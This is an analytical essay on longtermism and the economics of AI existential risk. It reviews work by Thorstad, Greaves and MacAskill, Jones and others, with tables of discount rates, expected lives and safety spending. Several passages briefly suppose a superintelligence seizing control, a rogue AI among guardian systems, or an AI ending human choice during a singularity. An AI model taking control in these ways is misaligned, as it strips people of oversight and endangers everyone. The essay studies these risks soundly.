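Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in extinction risk too weak. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord suggests that it could acquire virtues such as unity and patience, as a person does when growing up. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. A united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of these countries, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas a fall from one in six to one in 10,000 is more than a thousandfold. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

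However, the possibility that matters most for a singularity is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but sets it aside because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper.

The danger from AI may be a *transition risk*, which we run once while moving from one situation to another. Nuclear weapons are a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the weapons exist. If we survive the arrival of superintelligence, the danger may be over, and if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, it never threatened us. If so, treating AI as a constant hazard would exaggerate the chance that it eventually kills us.

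But removing the risk from AI is worth much less if other dangers remain high. Suppose that AI brings a 12% risk of extinction this century and none afterwards, while everything else brings a 5% risk in every century, for a total of about one in six this century. Removing the AI risk is then worth only 2.3 centuries, because something else would probably kill us within a few thousand years. If a successful AI also lowered every other risk to a combined 0.01% per century from next century on, removing the AI risk would be worth 1,140 centuries.

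AI might do that if it were aligned, meaning it reliably did what people wanted. It could detect new diseases before they spread and watch for anyone building a dangerous machine. If trustworthy AIs already controlled most computers and factories, a rogue system would be heavily outnumbered and have little room to grow. Rival states could jointly build and inspect AIs that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Lock-in could then make these arrangements permanent.

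All this would have to work almost without fail. If the guardians had a 1% chance per century of failing disastrously, the future would be worth about 100 centuries rather than 10,000. They would also have to cope with new dangers. Thorstad observes that people who think the risk is high today usually blame new technology, which is a reason to expect more danger as technology advances. A singularity could bring centuries of inventions within a few years. And any system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also oppress everyone permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

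Settling space would protect us well against natural disasters, since an asteroid would hit only one planet. But almost all of the risk in Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from human activity, and Thorstad doubts that an AI in control of the Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". The benefit of more settlements depends on whether a single threat could destroy them all. If ten settlements each had an independent 1% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in 10²⁰. But if one threat had a 0.1% chance of destroying every settlement that century, the risk of losing them all would be at least 0.1%, no matter how many there were.

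Settlements many light years apart would have years to prepare for a threat from another star. Thorstad expects that spreading that far will take many millennia, which is too late to keep the time of perils short. A singularity might speed up settlement, but it would also give a hostile AI faster ships.

### What if lasting safety has only a 5% chance?

Perhaps longtermists don't need lasting safety to be likely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* proposes a 5% or 10% chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will ensure our long-term survival. The next table tests this reply by assuming that extinction risk is one in six this century, then either falls to 0.01% per century or stays at one in six forever.

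| Chance that lasting safety follows | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 century |
| 0.5% | 9 centuries |
| 5% | 84 |
| 10% | 168 |
| Certain | 1,667 |

A 5% chance of lasting safety restores only about 5% of the value, but that is still 84 times as much as in the model with constant risk. The hopeful case contributes less than the pessimistic one only if the chance of lasting safety is below about one in 1,700. Thorstad's arguments are reasons to doubt the time of perils hypothesis, but they do not justify that much confidence that it is false, especially since he does not discuss AI.

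When a reader asked why the chance should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the post's writer called it "just my subjective judgement". The exact chance matters less than how far the risk falls in the hopeful case, and when. If the risk falls to 1% a century instead of 0.01%, a 5% chance of the hopeful case makes removing this century's risk worth less than two centuries. If it falls to 0.01%, but only after another nine centuries at one in six, removing this century's risk is worth 17 centuries.

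A subtler problem is that the table uses the same risk for this century in both cases, but a humanity capable of lasting safety might never have been in much danger. If its risk this century were only 1%, removing that risk would be worth 100 centuries in the hopeful case, and a 5% chance of that case would add five to the total. The total would then be about six centuries instead of 84. The reply works best if surviving this century depends on luck and even careless survivors have a reasonable chance of becoming safe.

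### How large a gamble would safety justify?

A singularity that ended the time of perils would also change the risk cutoff. The rule that the cutoff is 1 − 1/k applies only if the choice leaves later risks as they are. Suppose that a singularity would not improve daily life at all, but that success would lower the yearly hazard from h to h′ for good. Forgoing it is worth 1/(ρ + h) and success is worth 1/(ρ + h′), so the cutoff is

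(h − h′)/(h + ρ).

In the following table, success lowers the risk to 0.01% a century.

| ρ | Risk without the singularity: one in six a century | 5% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 34% |
| 1% | 15% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 1.7% |

The right-hand column is more appropriate if AI causes most of today's risk, because a society that forgoes AI avoids that part of it.

In Jones's model with η = 2 and unchanged lifespans, caring more about the far future made people much less willing to gamble on a singularity. Here it makes them more willing, because safety lasts, unlike a head start in consumption, and at ρ = 0 they would accept almost any risk.

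But the top row assumes that a singularity is the only way to become safe. If people could reach the same level of safety without AI after two more centuries, with a 5% risk of extinction in each, they would have a 90% chance of surviving that long. Without discounting, the cutoff would be only about 10%. It would be lower still if they could wait for a safer AI.

### Can we grow out of danger?

Waiting has its own risks if the present is dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows how faster progress could make humanity more likely to survive. In its basic model, the yearly chance of extinction depends only on the current level of technology, so the total risk at each level grows the longer we stay there.

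For example, if we need 100 years to get through a stage with a 0.2% annual risk of extinction, we have an 82% chance of surviving it. If technology advances twice as fast, we need 50 years and have a 90% chance. If we stop halfway, we face the 0.2% risk every year forever and eventually die out. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make us safer at first, but we would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

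This argument requires later technology to be so safe that the total hazard over all time is finite. Otherwise extinction is certain at any speed. It also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2, and humanity has an e^(−2), or 14%, chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and humanity has no chance. Making AI more capable without getting better at controlling it could speed up technology in this harmful way.

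Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety to improve because people can afford more of it as they get richer. Extra consumption then matters less to them, and they have more to lose. The hazard may rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, people consume a share x of what technology A allows, and the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1. For a given x, better technology raises the hazard, but cutting x lowers it more than proportionally.

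Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology becomes 16 times as productive and people consume an eighth of what it allows, they are still twice as rich as at the start, and the hazard is 16 × (1/8)², or a quarter, of its initial level. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year, continuing on this path gives humanity a 90% chance of never destroying itself. At 4% growth, the chance is 95%, because the hazard falls twice as fast. People choose this kind of path only if η is high enough.

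Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model in which consumption, not technology, caused the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model avoids this problem, but another of his objections still applies. The model assumes someone chooses the best policy for society as a whole, but each country bears only part of the loss from a global catastrophe and would rather let others pay to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner add that the Kuznets curve assumes humans remain in charge. If an AI took control during a singularity, people could no longer choose to consume less in exchange for more safety.

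Speed does not help in the same way with transition risks. If superintelligence will be equally dangerous whenever we build it, building it sooner only moves the danger forward, and if haste leaves less time for testing, it adds to the danger. Suppose that reaching safety takes T years, with a state risk of 0.1% per year and a transition risk of 250%/T, which is 10% for a 25-year transition and 2.5% for a 100-year one. The two risks add up to about 12.5% in both cases, and their total is lowest, at 10%, when the transition takes 50 years. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. For a singularity, that rate would be much lower if most of the danger came from rushing the transition.

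### Would admitting the risk make us neglect it?

People may be able to make themselves safer, but Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging the risk of extinction could weaken their motivation to do so.

A purely selfish person has the same reason to discount for extinction as for their own death. If each generation replaces the last, people who care about their descendants as much as themselves discount only for extinction, because having children offsets their own death but not the end of humanity. If 1% of people die each year and the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the person who cares about descendants at 0.1%.

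If both learn that the extinction hazard is really 1%, the selfish person's rate nearly doubles, to about 2%, but the other person's rises tenfold. The weight that the other person gives to a benefit in 100 years falls from 0.90 to 0.37, which makes any slow investment less attractive, including research to prevent extinction. Uncertainty about the date makes people impatient. If everyone knew that humanity would end in 2500, they would have no reason to give less weight to anything before then.

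The paradox depends on people treating the hazard as something they can't change. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure would lower it. This exception is broad, because few people would pay for safety measures they expected to fail. A measure that permanently lowered the hazard from 1% a year to 0.1% would extend humanity's expected future from 100 years to 1,000. The paradox is more convincing for small improvements. Permanently lowering the hazard by a tenth adds 111 years if it starts at 0.1%, but only 11 years if it starts at 1%.

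Accounting for the risk of extinction would probably change most people's behaviour only slightly. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted at an average of 33% a year, and note that economic models typically use about 5%. A risk of one in six per century is only 0.18% a year, so adding it would raise a 5% rate to about 5.2%. Someone who saw an even chance of extinction within ten years would have to add about 7 percentage points to their discount rate, which could change their plans considerably. But Growiec and Prettner say that governments now act as if the risk were close to zero, so impatience caused by fear of extinction can't be the main reason governments neglect the risk today.

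## Should very small chances of a vast future dominate present priorities?

If humanity has a long future, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and our effect on those people might matter more than anything we do for the living. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that it does. A later version of their argument appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, but the figures below come from the 2021 version.

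### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill claim that in the most important decisions people face, such as choosing a career or spending money that could go to any cause, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They also claim that each of these options does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They suggest the far future starts about a century from now.

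In their first premise, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as the standard to beat. The nets protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be hard to find a well-tested way to do more good in the near future.

The second premise is that the expected number of future lives is enormous. They use these estimates by Toby Newberry:

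| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios dominate the average even if they are very unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main estimate, and also try a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which rules out space settlement and digital minds.

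The third premise is that some of our actions have lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill, like Tarsney, look for states of the world that would probably persist for an extremely long time, such as extinction or rule by a superintelligence. If the world could soon enter either a good or a bad state of this kind, changing the odds even slightly makes an expected difference for as long as that state lasts.

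The last premise is that we can change those odds cheaply enough. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill note that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1% to 10%. They cautiously assume 0.1% over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that risk by at least 1%. That lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the first row of this table, which shows the lives that $100 would save in expectation.

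| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets (near-future benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The conclusion then follows by arithmetic. Suppose the best we can do for the far future is worth 100 units and the best we can do for the near future is worth one. If an option is worth at least 90 units overall, at least 89 of them must come from its effects on the far future.

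### Which numbers matter most?

On the restricted estimate, only the work on AI does more good than bednets, so the case without space settlement or digital minds depends on the AI figures. If those figures are right, AI work can do more good than bednets even if the future isn't vast. A one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk saves more than the 0.025 lives that bednets would if more than 25 billion people are still to come, which would take 250 years at ten billion lives a century. Even if extinction risk stayed at one in six per century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, the expected future would contain 50 billion lives and the AI work would do twice as much good as bednets.

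But Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard evidence supports their figure for the effect of spending on AI safety. Tarsney's deliberately cautious figure for the effect of $1 million on extinction risk is 500,000 times lower than theirs. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, his figure implies that $100 saves 0.0002 lives, less than a hundredth as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

They also say the argument would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference. If ten billion people are born every century and we count only those born at least 100 years from now, the AI work and the bednets are equally good when the rate is about 0.3% a year. At 0.075%, the median rate that philosophers chose in Nesje and colleagues' survey, the AI work is five times as good as the bednets. At the economists' median of 0.5%, it is half as good.

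Rejecting totalism, the view that extra happy lives make the world better, weakens the case for AI safety less than the case for preventing extinction. Many people with person-affecting views would not regard the absence of future generations as a loss. But if a superintelligence took over and filled the galaxy with minds of its own, a huge population would exist with or without safety work, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that such work could make those lives better.

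### A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point

In 2013, Bostrom extended the multiplication to a much larger future, with 10⁵⁴ years of life in computer simulations, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. Even if his estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, it would add 10⁵⁰ lives to the expected future. He then imagined lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻²⁰, which would have an expected value of 10³⁰ lives.

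Bostrom's own answer was 10²⁰ lives (a hundred billion times a billion), which is ten billion times too small. The mistake makes no practical difference, because either number is far larger than the world's present population. With 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, a reduction in risk of one part in 10⁴⁰ would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth.

He also gave a more cautious example without space settlement or digital minds. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* opens with this example and argues that such estimates are inflated. But even if the estimates are a million times too high, Bostrom's larger example still gives 10²⁴ lives. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has to question whether to multiply the number of lives by the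 change in risk.

### A thousand lives or a one-in-a-trillion chance

Greaves and MacAskill ask us to choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it prefers such a gamble to any certain good, however small the chance of winning, as long as the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

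Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 why it is hard to avoid. Start with a thousand lives saved for certain, then reduce the chance of success by a hundredth of itself and make the prize ten times as large. That looks like an improvement. After 2,750 such steps, the chance of success is about one in a trillion and the prize is a number with more than 2,700 digits. This leaves us with a trilemma:

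- We can accept every step and therefore the final gamble, which is fanatical.
- We can refuse some step, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timid*, because at that point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning.
- We can say that every step is an improvement but the last gamble is still no better than the first. "Better than" would then no longer be transitive, and we could not rank the options from best to worst.

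One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on total value. The ceiling in Jones's models limits how good one person's life can be, but to avoid fanaticism we also have to limit the value of adding more lives. Suppose n good lives are worth n/(n + 10¹²), which never reaches 1. If few other people exist, saving a thousand lives for certain is worth about 10⁻⁹, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize is worth at most 10⁻¹². The certain option is at least about a thousand times better.

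A ceiling has odd consequences, though. With this formula, 10¹⁴ lives for certain are worth 0.99, so we should refuse to exchange them for a 98% chance of any larger number, even 10¹⁰⁰. The right choice also depends on people we can't affect. If 10¹⁸ people already live good lives in distant galaxies, we are close to the ceiling, and a thousand more lives add only 10⁻²¹. The one-in-a-trillion chance of another 10¹⁸ adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is 500 times as much, so discovering those distant people could change whether we should save a thousand people here or take the gamble.

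The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022) that such results are worse than fanaticism itself. He added an even stranger case, in which someone knows they would prefer the gamble whatever they learned about distant people, but their theory tells them to refuse it until they find out. He concluded that we should accept that a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good.

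Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a million. But a nuclear power station with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year has less than a one-in-a-million chance of one on any given day. If its managers applied this rule to each day separately, they would never make repairs to prevent an accident. The same problem arises with donations. If $1 billion lowers the risk from AI by one in 100,000, each of the 100,000 people who give $10,000 lowers it by only one in ten billion. If they all ignore effects that small, the money is never raised.

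Greaves and MacAskill reply that, for a whole society, the probabilities aren't especially small. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to reduce risks of about one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill think spending $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) also suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

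This reply works for the restricted estimate, in which the AI work saves 4,000 times as many lives as bednets even if nobody ever leaves Earth. It works less well for the main estimate. The figure of 10²⁴ expected lives from settling the Solar System, for example, is based on a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle it. The chance that spending $1 billion both prevents a catastrophe and leads to that future is then one in 100 million. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities can therefore agree that the far future matters a great deal and still reject the astronomical figures.

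### Would slowing AI down help or harm?

Any action changes who meets whom and when, and so which people are later born. Either going to the shops or staying at home may eventually cause the birth of a tyrant. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we can ignore such effects because we have no reason to think either option more likely to cause them. We are *clueless* in a more troubling way when we have good reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them.

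Take a campaign to delay superintelligence by a year. Suppose the delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point if careful developers kept their lead, because they would have more time for safety research. If a less careful rival overtook them, the delay would raise the risk by five points. The following table assumes 10¹⁴ future lives.

| Chance that the rival takes the lead | Average change in risk | Expected lives |
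|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.70 points | 700 billion gained |
| 15% | −0.10 | 100 billion gained |
| 18% | +0.08 | 80 billion lost |
| 30% | +0.80 | 800 billion lost |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 15% chance from an 18% chance, yet the campaign is excellent in one case and terrible in the other. Speeding AI up is no safer, because if it had the opposite effects, the table would apply with gains and losses reversed. Even general progress could be good or bad. Ord finds in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that advancing progress has negative value if it also brings forward humanity's end. A larger future increases the possible gains and losses but gives us no evidence about which to expect.

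Some philosophers think that in such cases we should work with a range of probabilities, and call one option better only if it comes out ahead at every point in the range. On this view, if the chance of losing the lead is between 5% and 30%, neither delaying nor going ahead is better. The far future could then matter a great deal and still not determine which option we should choose.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that work on AI safety is as likely to harm as to help. It could backfire, for instance by making a dangerous system reliable enough to sell. But even with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, $100 would save two lives on average on the restricted estimate, 80 times as many as if it were spent on bednets. This is a good answer for someone prepared to say 51%, but not for someone who thinks anything from 45% to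 55% is reasonable. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include estimates that pessimistic, though they are less sure of this than they are that such pessimism would be unreasonable as a single best estimate.

We may also have missed important considerations. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they had no idea how much good science could do. They answer that we can include a category for "all the other possibilities" and still choose the best option we know of. That is reasonable advice for someone who has to choose, but the medieval longtermists could have followed it and still tried to spread Christianity by force.

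Another answer is to put off the decision by paying for research into what would help or by saving money for people who will know more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a national fund with a constitutional duty to benefit the far future. If such a fund earned 5% a year and had a 2% annual chance of falling into the wrong hands, its expected value would grow by about 3% a year. But the fund would help nobody if superintelligence arrived in ten years and killed everyone.

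We are also clueless about the long-run effects of bednets, so cluelessness is not a reason to prefer them to work on AI. The children bednets save will have descendants, use energy and perhaps do research, and any of this could affect the far future for better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their comparison. If we count far-future effects for AI but not for malaria, we treat the two causes differently for no good reason.

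### What may the future demand of us?

Even if an option would do the most good, we may have no duty to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and doing so violates no serious moral constraint. They think giving to charity and choosing a career usually meet these conditions.

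Some philosophers reject the first step because they do not add up small benefits to different people. On the figures above, spending $4,000 on AI safety raises each future person's chance of a good life by only one in 25 billion. If the same money spent on bednets protects a thousand people and saves one of them, it raises each person's chance of surviving by one in a thousand. If we compare the strongest individual claim on each side, bednets take priority, no matter how many future people there are.

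Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also excuse people from voting or from fighting in a just war, because one voter or soldier hardly changes anyone else's prospects. They acknowledge in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Bednets don't save identified people either, since nobody knows in advance which child would have died, but one in a thousand is still a far larger chance than one in 25 billion.

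Duties to particular people matter too. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a parent may be permitted to save their own child whatever else is at stake. They also allow that there may be an absolute limit on how much sacrifice morality can require, like the one Parfit proposed, but they doubt that any society is close to it, or that many people in rich countries are.

Rights are less of an obstacle to AI safety research than to launching a superintelligence, because paying researchers violates nobody's rights. But if 10²⁴ lives are at stake, raising the chance of a good future by one in a billion is worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, far more than the eight billion that could be lost in a failed launch. A company could use that calculation to justify risking everyone's life without consent. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view permits atrocities. They argue that the rules against atrocities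 are close to absolute and that there is nearly always another way to do about as much good. Their main argument also considers only options that do no net harm in the near future.

Someone who believes in rights can agree that the far future has enormous value, and even that we should do much more for it, but deny that its value alone determines what we may do.

### Who decides what the future needs?

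Some critics object less to longtermism's logic than to its political effects. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that future people matter but argues that longtermism draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does. Its example is Open Philanthropy, which has spent $336 million on AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship also placed someone in the office of a US senator who went on to help lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

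Critics concerned with democratic control argue persuasively that once we assume superintelligence is coming, we debate how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should be in charge. They think this suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and seem responsible without changing how they make money. They also object to multiplying experts' guesses as if they were measured frequencies, because such calculations include extinction, which is easy to count, and leave out dignity and justice.

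Longtermists have replies to some of these objections. Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires only a small chance of an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence being inevitable. Some of the people most worried about extinction also want a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. We also can't avoid guessing, since a government that ignores a danger because nobody can measure it has in effect guessed that the danger is small.

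The loss to people alive today is harder to dismiss. At $4,000 a life, $336 million could have saved 84,000 people from malaria, and those people had no say in how it was spent. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, the money instead lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one in 300,000. Whether that was worthwhile depends on a number nobody has measured.

Longtermists and their critics sometimes want the same things. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which might then fail to deal with existential threats. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that people who care equally about all times should try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might be locked in during this century. Someone who agrees with both could support holding AI companies to account as a way of helping the far future.

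Public opinion gives each side some support. *Lay people prioritize extinction prevention but not above all other societal issues*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but they did not put it above every other problem.

*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a much more hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that longtermists view the world from no particular standpoint and so cannot see injustices, such as racism, that can only be understood historically. It adds that anti-racist and environmental movements were working for a liveable future long before philosophers began counting future lives. It also objects that longtermists treat climate change as less urgent than AI because some people would probably survive it, even if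 billions died.

A longtermist can accept that last criticism without giving up the multiplication. In the online discussion *Summary thread*, Gustav Alexandrie describes his work with Maya Eden on whether populations recover from disasters. If the population never recovers, preventing a catastrophe that kills 10% of people is worth a tenth as much as preventing extinction. Preventing extinction therefore gets special priority only if the population would at least partly recover from a smaller catastrophe, and Alexandrie and Eden find that standard population models do not guarantee this.

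The essay also attacks the movement's finances. The charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation. An argument can be sound whoever paid for it, but the funding is a reason to check the figures carefully, because estimates of how much good AI safety research does often come from people whose work depends on funding for it.

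### Why economists have contributed so little

Economists might be expected to estimate many of the missing figures. In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) argue that they rarely try because their profession overvalues "hardness", meaning formal mathematics and precise estimates of cause and effect. Economists can measure how class size affects exam results because thousands of schools provide data, but nobody has data on past intelligence explosions, and editors of leading journals have little interest in expert forecasts, interviews or historical case studies.

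Economists also prefer to infer values from behaviour instead of arguing for them, which is why many take the discount rate from market returns. The Noys think that economics is best at providing general frameworks, such as Ramsey's theory of saving, and much weaker at estimating numbers for an event that has never happened.

As an example from climate economics, they report that the damage from warming in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, is 0.00236 times the square of the rise in temperature. If we read this as a share of world output, 3 degrees of warming costs 2%, 6 degrees costs 8%, and even 15 degrees costs only 53%. The formula is easy to use, but it doesn't allow for a collapse.

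The Noys wrote this before ChatGPT appeared. In September 2025, Shakked Noy reported in the same online discussion that research on the economics of AI had grown enormously but was still mostly about the short term, and that more speculative work showed no sign of reaching the top journals. Some economists do such work anyway, as the models by Jones and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner show, but their colleagues' silence is better evidence of how economists build careers than of whether longtermism is right.

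Loi and colleagues think longtermists trust numbers too much, while the Noys think economists ignore questions they can't answer with good numbers. Both could be right. A rough estimate can be better than none if people keep its uncertainty in mind.

### Does the far future decide everything?

Greaves and MacAskill's claim is narrower than many critics assume. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that even the moral duty Greaves and MacAskill propose applies only to the most important decisions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish this *minimal* longtermism from an *expansive* kind. On the expansive view, the far future determines the value of our options in nearly every decision, and would still do so if we spent much more on it. They point out that the standard argument supports only the minimal kind, but they do not decide which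 is more plausible.

The gap between the two depends partly on how quickly we run out of good ways to help. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on reducing AI risk, and each time this amount doubles, an extra $100 does half as much good. The table shows how much the world would have to spend before an extra $100 did as much good when spent on bednets.

| Expected future lives | AI work compared with bednets now | Yearly spending at which they are equal |
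|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 4,000 times as good | $400 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | 40 million times | $4,000 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 40 trillion times | $4 billion trillion |

The first figure is less than half a per cent of the world's yearly output, so a society could pay it and still have plenty of money for hospitals, courts and clean air. The second is more than 30 times everything the world produces in a year. Distrust of tiny probabilities might bring us down from the bottom row to the top one. An objection that does only this still leaves a strong case for spending far more on the future, but it defeats the claim that the future should take priority over everything else. On the restricted estimate, the AI work is not worth even the first $100 if it does as little good as Tarsney's cautious figure implies. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the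 world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects.

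## Is the far future needed to justify acting now?

Many forecasts put a singularity within the lifetimes of people already born, so their interests alone may be enough to justify preparing for it. Welfare this soon still counts under ordinary discounting. At 3% a year, welfare in 2030 (four years from now) keeps about 89% of its weight, and welfare in 2050 (24 years from now) keeps about 49%. Even at 7%, the higher of the two standard American rates, the weights are about 76% and 20%.

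If only people alive today count, their ageing matters more than the discount rate. Even without discounting, someone with 40 years left to live would lose 36 of them if everyone died in 2030, but only 16 if everyone died in 2050. People born in the meantime would not count. The present-lives case for acting now is therefore strongest if a singularity comes soon.

### A hundred thousand dollars each

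In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than a year's GDP per head because a person who dies loses decades of life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head.

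That is what removing the whole risk would be worth. How much we should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, society spends a share s of its income on safety for several years and then faces a single risk of extinction. It should keep raising s until another dollar does as much good when people consume it as when they spend it on safety. This gives the rule

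s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, and a risk of 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

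In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, spending another would remove half of what was left, and so on. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the risk between 0% and 2%, along with the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time until the danger arrives. The table shows the recommended yearly spending as a share of GDP.

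| Result | Only people alive now | One future generation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| Average of the simulations | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations that justify at least 1% | 65% | 84% |
| Simulations that justify nothing | 33% | 15% |

The second column adds only as many future people as are alive today, while Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the future population is about 12,500 times as large. Even adding so few people roughly doubles the recommended spending. A higher risk has a similar effect. When Jones let the risk range up to 10% and counted only the living, the average rose to 20.7%.

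### Do the sums add up?

These shares seem much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's income to the average person. But spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 158% of a year's income and eliminates only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to calculate the gain in safety from ten years of spending, but the cost from only one.

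If we count the cost of all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. By a rough calculation, fewer than one in five simulations would then justify any spending for the sake of people alive today. The 1.8% from the simpler rule becomes the total for the ten years, or 0.18% a year.

The corrected model can still justify large sums. If we include one future generation, the best amount to spend in the main case is about 5% of GDP a year. If we count only the living but raise the risk from 1% to 5%, it is about 8%. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So his claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, without counting future generations, holds only if the risk is higher than he assumes or the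 spending is more effective.

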